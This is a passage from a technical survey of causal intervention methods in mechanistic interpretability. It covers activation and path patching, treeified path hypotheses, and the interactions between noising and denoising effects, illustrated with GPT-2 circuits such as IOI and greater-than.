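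The objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the answer, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes about half of the logit difference, even if this rarely reverses the answer. They also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such directions reveal something the layer has learned. As Wu and colleagues say, a successful patch can still show what the network would do in that state, but this doesn't establish how the network behaves on real inputs.

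In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching individual values can push an activation outside its natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if a component's two values always lie within a circle of radius r around zero, taking the first from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. They also measured shifts away from natural activations for three existing methods: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into features), and DAS. None of these methods replaces a whole head's output, so the shifts in ordinary sweeps may differ in size.

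Whether a shift matters depends on the claim being tested. If it doesn't affect later layers, conclusions about the final output still hold. But a shift can activate a hidden pathway. In one small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the average difference between classes A and B to an input from class B changes the answer to A. For one of the two possible B inputs, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The test therefore appears to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses to recognise A. Other shifts have no effect in one context but change the answer in another.

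Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that learn a direction, such as DAS. During training, they penalize the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In synthetic tests, a version using only the penalty also transferred better to classes outside the training set. They caution that reducing the distance doesn't rule out active hidden pathways. The penalty also doesn't apply to replacing a head's output with its value from another prompt, because that involves no learned direction.

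### What to report

To judge a patching result, a reader needs an example of each kind of prompt pair and needs to know which tokens differ, how many pairs the researchers used and whether they excluded prompts that the model answers wrongly. Excluding those prompts can remove much of the data, since GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts correctly. The reader also needs the metric's values in the clean and corrupted runs, because a normalised score doesn't show them. The report should also state the direction of patching, the source of the replacement value, the scale of any noise and the size of any layer window.

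If the conclusion is about a component in general, repeating the experiment with a second kind of input pair and a second metric can show how much the conclusion depends on the first choices. For a direction inside a component, Makelov and colleagues compare the result with patching the whole component, and with patching the direction again without the part that cannot affect the output. Both comparisons take little compute. Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far patched activations depart from natural ones in ways that later layers can use, and to repeat the intervention in different contexts, though they concede that checking every context is infeasible.

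## Path patching: intervening on connections

An activation patching score combines all the routes by which a head can affect the answer. Take again the model with one head and one MLP layer, where the head's output a appears twice:

logits = (x + a + m(x + a)) U

Let a′ be the head's output on the corrupted prompt. Activation patching replaces both copies of a with a′. Replacing only the first copy gives the effect of the direct route from the head to the logits, and replacing only the second gives the effect of the route through the MLP layer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the distinction in terms of the graph, where intervening on a node gives its total effect on a later node and intervening on the edge between them gives the direct effect.

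In the IOI circuit, noising an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference, and so does noising a name mover. The two scores don't show that the name mover acts on the logits and the S-inhibition head acts on the name mover. Effects along different routes can also cancel, so a head that adds 1 to the logit difference directly and takes 1 away through later heads would score zero.

### The algorithm in four runs

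Path patching replaces a component's output only on chosen connections. In the version Wang and colleagues introduced, the sender is always an attention head, and the receiver is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing the query at the current position with the key at every position it can read, then uses those weights to average the values. A sender can therefore change which positions a later head attends to, through the query or keys, or what information it takes from those positions, through the values.

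The procedure is a form of noising:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value, let everything after the receiver respond, and read the metric.

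Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks the indirect routes. If they weren't frozen, the altered stream would change the outputs of heads between the sender and the receiver, and those changes would also reach the receiver. Step 4 restores the sender's clean output, so the change enters the run only at the receiver.

Step 3 does not freeze the MLP layers or layer normalisation, so a route from the sender through an MLP layer to the receiver counts as direct in this scheme. Only routes through other heads count as indirect.

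In pseudocode, for one prompt pair:

```
clean = run(clean_prompt), saving all activations
corrupted = run(corrupted_prompt), saving all activations

for each sender:
    recorded = run(clean_prompt),
        with the sender's output from corrupted
        and all other head outputs from clean,
        saving the inputs of all later heads
    for each receiver after the sender:
        patched = run(clean_prompt),
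            with the receiver's input from recorded
        effect = metric(clean) - metric(patched)
```

The first two runs can be reused for every sender and receiver. The third can be reused for every receiver of one sender, because with the other heads frozen, recording one head's input does not affect another's. The fourth has to be repeated for each sender–receiver pair, so a full survey takes a lot of compute. *APP* (2025) tries to reduce this compute by pruning the model first. A researcher can also patch a group of receivers together in one run, but this measures only their joint effect. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the third run already gives the patched logits, so the fourth is unnecessary.

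### Working back to the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues found it easiest to start at the logits. They used path patching to find the heads that affected the logits directly, then made those heads the receivers to find the heads that affected them, and so on. At each stage they averaged the effect over more than 200 prompt pairs. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero, and the tokens refer to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

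| Receiver | Heads found | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at the last token | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 | 5 |
| Queries of the name movers at the last token | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" | Duplicate token heads 0.1, 3.0; induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | 4 |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" | Less clear-cut duplicate token head 0.10 and induction heads 5.8, 5.9 | 3 |
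| Keys of the induction heads at "went" | Previous token heads 2.2, 4.11 | 2 |
| Logits again, after disabling the name movers | Backup name movers | 8 |

Path patching located the heads at each stage but didn't show what those heads did, so Wang and colleagues ran other experiments. For the name movers, they simulated a head attending entirely to one name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head then raised most. The name was among them in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in the heads' whole outputs from prompts that changed one property at a time. The position of the first "John" accounted for about 2.31 of the logit difference and the identity of the name for about 0.99.

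The table shows the mechanism when read from the bottom up. Previous token heads mark "went" as the word that follows "John". At the second "John", induction heads find that mark, duplicate token heads find the first "John", and both output the position of that first "John". The S-inhibition heads move this information to the last token, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

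This search covered only the inputs the researchers chose to trace. They left out the name movers' values because these heads seemed simply to copy the name they attended to, and their keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little information about the task. Both reasons are reasonable, but the search would have missed any head that acted mainly through those inputs. The count of 26 heads also depends on a cut-off, because Wang and colleagues included backup name movers only if their effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

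MLP layers can't appear in the table because the procedure counts them as part of the direct routes. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, treated MLP layers as nodes. Their prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where GPT-2 small should prefer continuations above 32. Their corrupted prompts changed the starting year to one ending in 01. Path patching to the logits picked out MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1.

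Tracing further back required several paths at a time. MLP layer 10 writes both to the logits and to MLP layer 11, so to find what the circuit received through layer 10, Hanna and colleagues patched two paths together for each candidate C:

C → MLP 10 → logits

C → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits

Continuing through MLP layer 8, they reached six more heads, which attend to the starting year. They then gave the clean prompt only to the paths in this circuit and the corrupted prompt to the rest of the model. Their metric, the total probability of years after the starting year minus that of all other years, kept 89.5% of its original value. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%, so the model favoured wrong years.

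Researchers still use the staged search on larger models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds four groups of heads this way. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a five-stage search that patches queries and values separately. The resulting circuit contains 38 of the model's 672 heads and has an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. Pruning removed every head from one of the groups, which suggests that path patching can select heads that the circuit doesn't need.

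### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths. In their framework, a hypothesis lists the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour. They test it by feeding the clean input to the listed paths and a corrupted input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

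Paths share components, so it isn't obvious how to give two of them different inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by copying any node whose output several later nodes use, along with everything before it, so that each later node has its own copy. They call this operation "treeify" because it turns the graph into a tree, in which each copy of the input belongs to exactly one path.

Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

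G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. Labelling the occurrences separately gives the treeified function:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With the same value in all four places, this is the original network. Suppose a researcher believes that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, even though both layers matter. No experiment on whole nodes can express this claim, because corrupting f₀ would also change what f₀ sends straight to the output. In the treeified function, it is enough to put the corrupted input in x₃ and the clean input everywhere else:

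f₁(f₀(corrupted) + clean) + f₀(clean) + clean

As a made-up example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 2. The network outputs 3² + 2 + 1 = 12 on the clean input and 6² + 4 + 2 = 42 on the corrupted one.

| Corrupted copy | Path | Output | Change from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | input → output | 13 | 1 |
| x₁ | input → f₀ → output | 14 | 2 |
| x₂ | input → f₁ → output | 19 | 7 |
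| x₃ | input → f₀ → f₁ → output | 28 | 16 |
| All four | | 42 | 30 |

The path the researcher thought unimportant has the largest effect of the four, so the hypothesis fails badly. The single-path changes add up to 26 rather than 30 because f₁ squares the sum of its inputs from two of the paths.

When a hypothesis treats several paths as unimportant, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all of them the same corrupted input. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later node averages their outputs. If each component received a different corrupted input, the average might be a value that no single input could produce, which sharing one input avoids. Sharing the input also saves computation. In the example, the software needs to compute f₀(corrupted) only once, however many paths use it.

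The patched output above is a deterministic version of what causal inference calls a path-specific effect, which is the effect of a treatment along chosen paths. Ordinary activation patching can be described in the same way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) equates denoising a component with the path-specific effect along all paths through that component, with every path around it blocked.

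To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues choose a measure of dissimilarity δ, such as the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two distributions. With H for the patched network, they define

average unexplained effect = average of δ(G(clean), H(clean, corrupted))

average total effect = average of δ(G(clean), G(corrupted))

proportion explained = 1 − average unexplained effect / average total effect

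In the invented example, the claim that every path matters except the one through both layers leaves 16 of 30 unexplained, so it scores 47%. Testing the opposite claim, that only that path matters, means corrupting the other three, which gives an output of 4² + 4 + 2 = 22. This claim leaves 10 of 30 unexplained and scores 67%. A hypothesis can also score below zero if corrupting some of the paths changes the output more than corrupting all of them.

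Taking the dissimilarity on each input before averaging prevents errors from cancelling. If a circuit raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average logit difference doesn't change, but the average unexplained effect is 2. Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the IOI circuit as a difference between two averages, which allows cancellation, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. Discrepancies on individual prompts could therefore be larger than the 87% figure suggests.

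The denominator can also inflate the score. A model that is confidently right on clean inputs has a very large loss when it receives a corrupted input but is scored against the original answer, so even a poor hypothesis appears to explain nearly 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest replacing the denominator in such cases with the loss of a uniform guess.

### Testing an account of induction heads

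Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Newport Folk" has appeared in the text, an induction head at a later "Newport" raises the score of "Folk". In the simplest account, this takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer, at the position of "Folk", records that the preceding word was "Newport". The induction head, at the second "Newport", attends to the position with that record and copies the word there.

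They tested the account in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The attention patterns had suggested that head 0.0 was the previous token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, with random other texts as corrupted inputs, and measured dissimilarity as the absolute change in the model's loss on each token. They defined 0% as the result of corrupting every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

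According to the account, the induction heads' values should depend only on the word to be copied, their query only on the current word, and their keys only on what passes through the previous token head. Each of these claims on its own explained between about half and two thirds of the effect, but together they explained 28.2%.

| Version of the account | Values | Query | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
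| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Adds same-position paths through the first layer | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Adds a window of recent words | | | | 55.2% |
| Adds direct matching of repeated words | | | | 73.5% |

The first refinement was based on the attention patterns. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so their outputs contain a transformed copy of the word there, and the induction heads could have learned to read that copy as well as the original. Adding these paths greatly improved the scores for the values and the query. For the keys, the researchers allowed paths through all the first-layer heads but only from the preceding word, and the score hardly changed.

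This suggested that earlier words mattered too. Head 0.6 attends to several recent words, which would let the model match a phrase of two or three words rather than a single word. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the query and keys to a window of three, the shortest that performed well. This raised the proportion explained for query and keys together from 52.5% to 59.5%.

To find what was still missing, they looked at individual tokens where the patched and original models disagreed. The patched model did worse on repeated names such as "Newport", whether or not the surrounding words matched. They propose that head 1.5 also follows a cruder rule, which they call parroting: a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again. Results on two subsets of the data support this. By the formula above, the account with the longer window explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where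 induction helps, but only about 46% on tokens that merely repeat an earlier, uncommon word. Adding the paths by which head 1.5 could recognise the word itself raised the total to 73.5%.

The original account therefore described only part of what the two heads do, and the final account still has an average error of about 0.19 per token. Each refinement also adds paths, so part of any gain comes from making a less specific claim, which the score does not penalize. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare hypotheses directly only when the hypotheses have the same number of paths.

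A high proportion explained means that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may have the same effect. If identical components decide an output by majority vote, any majority of them explains 100%, even though the rest also vote. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to complete with a somewhat larger number. They left all the MLP layers intact and corrupted the paths through all heads except 9.1 and 8.8. This recovered 72.8%, and keeping eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%, though the other 136 may still contribute. The evidence that 9.1 and 8.8 matter is stronger, because both also belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found for prompts about years.

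### Scoring whole paths

In the sender–receiver procedure of Wang and colleagues, patching an edge changes the receiver's input, which changes its output to every later component. The measured effect therefore includes all the paths that continue from the receiver. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) proposed Isolating Path Effects, which scores one complete path at a time, from the input embeddings to the logits.

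The method follows a change along the path and hides it from everything else. For a path through components a, b and c, with x_b and x_c as the ordinary clean inputs of the later two,

Δ_a = a's corrupted output − a's clean output

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

The researchers add Δ_c to the clean final residual stream and recompute the logits. In a second version, they remove the path instead of replacing its content, by setting Δ_a to minus the clean output. For the path through both layers of the invented network, the changes are 4 − 2 = 2 and then 5² − 3² = 16, the same as corrupting x₃ alone. This quantity is therefore the one that treeifying gives for a single path. The researchers add an efficient way to compute it, which reruns only the components on the path, and an automatic search for paths worth scoring.

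The search starts at the logits and extends paths backwards one component at a time, dropping any partial path whose effect is below a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never contributes more than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail if two extensions have large opposite effects, because these can cancel, leaving the partial path below the threshold, and the search then drops both.

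On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges. These figures don't count the extra components that the search included. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a circuit-finding competition. One measure is how far circuits of different sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. The version with corrupted inputs scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, among the best results. In Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it scored 0.57, while random circuits scored 0.72.

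Exact patching of single edges also scored 0.02 on the GPT-2 task, so the competition gives no evidence that isolating paths finds better circuits. It wasn't a direct test, though, because the benchmark accepts scores only for nodes and edges. Brunello and colleagues had to give each edge the sum of its paths' scores, which discards which edges belong together. Chen, Yang and colleagues also isolate linear chains of components, which they call skill paths, but they extract them from a circuit that another method has already found.

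For Qwen-2.5, Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search stopped too early and found too few edges. It would find more with a lower threshold, but the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially as the threshold falls. They consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

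## When components do not act independently

Ranking components by their scores in a sweep, or adding the scores up, assumes that each component would have about the same effect whatever the others were doing. This assumption can fail with only two components. Suppose m₁ and m₂ each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

If the output is m₁ × m₂, the network needs both components. Noising either one takes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising either one does nothing, because the other is still 0. If the output is the larger of the two values, one component is enough, so noising either has no effect and denoising either has an effect of 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case an AND circuit and the second an OR circuit.

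| Output | Noising effect of either component | Denoising effect of either component | Effect of patching both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ × m₂ (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Larger of m₁ and m₂ (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| m₁ + m₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The individual effects add up to the joint effect only in the last row. The two noising effects add up to twice the joint effect for the AND circuit and to zero for the OR circuit.

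Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron activates only if both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the head restores "Nobel" but not "Peace", so the neuron does not activate and the head's measured effect is zero.

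### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues give an exact expression for the disagreement in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. For any component c,

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = L(clean) − L(corrupted | do(c ← c(clean))) − L(clean | do(c ← c(corrupted))) + L(corrupted)

The expression is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, written in terms of the four metric values. The AND circuit gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the OR circuit gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the plain sum gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A positive interaction means the component matters more when everything else is clean. The invented head with a denoising effect of 2 and a noising effect of 0.5 has an interaction of −1.5.

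Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, following a convention that came after Pearl's.

Components can interact almost anywhere in a transformer because the residual stream adds their outputs together. When one head's output is patched, the rest of the stream, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer, still comes from the run's own prompt. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the patched and unpatched parts, so the effect of changing either part depends on the other.

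In the small network from the discussion of path patching, the first layer f₀ doubles its input and the second layer f₁ squares its input. If z is the stream after f₀, the output is z² + z. The clean input 1 gives z = 2 + 1 = 3 and an output of 12. The corrupted input 2 gives z = 4 + 2 = 6 and an output of 42. Denoising f₀ gives z = 2 + 2 = 4 and an output of 20, while noising it gives z = 4 + 1 = 5 and an output of 30. The interaction is 12 − 20 − 30 + 42 = 4. If f₁ doubled its input instead of squaring it, the four outputs would be 9, 12, 15 and 18, and the interaction would be 9 − 12 − 15 + 18 = 0.

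Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if either the component's output or the bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the effects of changing the two add, as they do when everything downstream is linear. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of how far the component's output moves between the prompts, how far the bypass moves, and the greatest curvature of the metric in the region between the four runs. In the small network, the component moves by −2, the bypass moves by −1 and the second derivative is 2, so the product is exactly 4. Curvature also limits how well a gradient can estimate an effect.

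Prompts that differ less should therefore give noising and denoising effects that agree better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by ranking all the attention heads by each effect and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Task and corrupted prompt | GPT-2 small | Lowest value given for a larger model |
|---|---|---|
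| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 | |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 | |
| Gender bias | 0.603 | |
| Greater-than, starting year ending in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 | 0.15 (GPT-2 medium) |

The figure for gender bias is lower than one might expect. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects for gender bias nearly added up to the total effect, which implies a small interaction. But even a small interaction can reorder heads whose effects are small, and a rank correlation weights those heads as heavily as the important ones.

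The problem is also easy to miss in tests on artificial models. Researchers often evaluate circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into weights, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most patches affect only operations whose other inputs have not changed.

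### Two rankings of the IOI heads

The disagreement has a clear pattern for GPT-2 small on IOI. These values are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, in units of logit difference, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The 144 heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
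| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The S-inhibition heads behave like the head in the "Nobel Peace" example. Their signal only redirects the name movers' attention. The corrupted prompt names three other people instead of "Mary" and "John", so redirecting attention within it can't raise the score of "Mary", and denoising shows almost no effect. In the clean run, both names are present, and losing the signal hurts performance considerably.

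The name movers show the opposite pattern. Patching a clean name mover output into the corrupted run has a large effect because that run has no other source of "Mary". In the clean run, other heads also supply the name, and the negative name movers counteract it. Noising head 9.9 removes part of what the negative name movers respond to, so they counteract the name less, and the logit difference falls by only 0.294. For head 9.6, the rest of the model more than compensates, so noising raises the logit difference and makes this name mover appear to be the third most harmful head in the model.

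Neither effect alone ranks the heads correctly. Suppose we keep the top 26 heads, the size of the IOI circuit. Ranking by noising includes all nine heads that detect the repetition (the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads), but leaves out head 9.6 and one of the backup heads that most resemble a name mover. Ranking by denoising puts the three name movers first but leaves out eight of those nine heads. Ranking by the absolute value of the noising effect, as Kramár and colleagues do, would move 9.6 up to ninth place, but it would appear to be a harmful head.

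The two rankings can agree partly because both miss the same heads, so choosing prompt pairs for which they agree is not necessarily safer. With the names swapped, the agreement rises to 0.919, but the noising ranking leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Both prompts in the swapped pair repeat a name, so both rankings miss heads that detect the repetition.

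### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues encountered this kind of compensation before anyone had measured interaction in transformers. After finding the three name movers, they disabled all three at once to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then found eight backup name movers, of which only four closely resembled the originals. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two attended to mentions of the subject.

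McGrath and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed a whole attention layer from a language model during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. They therefore warn against ranking components by total effect, which does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the compensation was only about 70% of the loss, so the original component usually still shows up, but with a score that is much too low.

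Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at ordinary text instead, mostly a million tokens of training data, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They compared how far the logit of the correct next token moved with how far it should have moved if nothing downstream had reacted:

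self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is replaced, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token for the same head. On some tokens, the model did better when a head that had been helping was replaced.

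Part of the repair occurs without any other component changing its output. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, because the head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream. Layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If removing the head shrinks the divisor by a factor of 1.02, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, so treating the scale as constant is only an approximation. Another part comes from small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less once the head is removed.

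Self-repair and interaction are different quantities, although both make a noising score smaller than expected. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference directly, and a later layer always subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds. Noising and denoising both give an effect of 0.3, so the interaction is zero even though the self-repair is 0.7. Patching in both directions can't reveal this kind of compensation, but path patching from the head straight to the logits can, because it measures the direct effect of 1.

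Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like repair is a steady opposition of this sort, already present before any ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They moved these core neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and measured the contribution of later neurons and directions at each step.

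The contributions followed roughly straight lines as the signal weakened, whereas a true backup should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then switch on. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted two intermediate steps fairly well. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

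There is good evidence that these components are active even without a failure, but it comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues picked the candidates by the words they promote or suppress. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) shows that compensation in GPT-2 XL comes from greater support by the remaining components as well as from weaker opposition. With ten heads removed, greater support made up 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and with twenty or more removed it was at least twice as large as the reduction in opposition. A constant slope also cannot explain the interaction of −2.281 for head 9.9, which requires the response of the other components to differ between the clean and corrupted runs.

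### Causes that single patches miss

Philosophers have long distinguished ways an effect can have more than one sufficient cause, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these distinctions to patching. In overdetermination, the causes act together. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one cause and looking for a change identifies neither throw as a cause. In preemption, one cause acts before the other can. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown.

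Backup heads are a case of preemption, and a researcher can find them by removing the known components and searching again. Overdetermination is harder to detect because removing any one component doesn't change the output. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, which works for the OR circuit above because denoising finds both of its components. He also notes that researchers had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effect, so each still has a measurable effect of its own. The main risk may therefore be that this effect falls below the researcher's threshold, rather than that a sweep misses the component completely.

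Mueller argues that missing even a few components is a problem, because a model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic rather than random.

Mueller raises a related problem about chains. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. In the same way, a component can strongly affect a second component that strongly affects the output, and still have no effect on the output. One remedy is to change the metric. Earlier work on Pythia 70M, a very small language model, had traced its ability to continue numbered lists to a feature with no visible inputs. Mueller used that feature's activation as the metric and found the features that fed into it, first for particular numbers,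 then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, labeled edges by comparing a circuit found by noising with one of equal size found by denoising. Edges only in the noising circuit counted as AND, edges only in the denoising circuit as OR, and edges in both as additive. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR edges, removing one did little damage, and for additive edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

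The result for single OR edges partly follows from the selection, because these are the edges that noising failed to pick. The result for AND edges is better evidence, since the selection doesn't guarantee that removing a second edge adds so little effect. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes additive edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and these are labeled AND.

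In the IOI circuit, OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles. This fits the idea that heads doing the same job can substitute for each other, while heads doing successive steps cannot. Combining the two directions gave more complete circuits, meaning that removing them damaged the model more, but it did not significantly improve faithfulness. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to claim their circuits are better than existing ones.

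### Patching sets of components

A faithfulness test patches many components together, and the result can differ greatly from the sum of the separate effects. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define

cross-interaction = noising effect of A and B together − noising effect of A − noising effect of B

The cross-interaction measures how much A's effect grows once B is corrupted. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND circuit and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR circuit. These signs are the reverse of those for the single-component interaction, which compares a component's effect in clean surroundings with its effect in corrupted ones. A larger set has a further term for every group of three or more components, and the number of these groups grows exponentially with the size of the set.

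Hanna and colleagues described the early MLP layers of the greater-than circuit largely as a chain. In a chain, corrupting one layer also corrupts the input to the next, so every cross-interaction should be negative. But the interaction between MLP layers 1 and 2 is positive, which means the two layers partly compensate for each other. Removing layer 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and removing layer 2 alone lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

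The most striking case is the IOI circuit as a whole. Replacing the outputs of its 26 heads with their values from the corrupted prompt lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop is smaller with all heads replaced on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't be the cause. The other 118 heads account for the gap. They help when the circuit is intact, since replacing their outputs then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's outputs have been replaced, also replacing theirs raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been favoring the wrong name, which no score for these heads taken from the intact model would predict.

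Cross-interactions can also be used to test whether the backup heads take over from the name movers. If they do, their noising effects should grow once the name movers are gone. Head 10.2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Wang and colleagues selected backup heads by the size of their influence after the name movers were gone, not by how much it had grown, so a head that had been contributing all along could qualify.

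### Using the interaction

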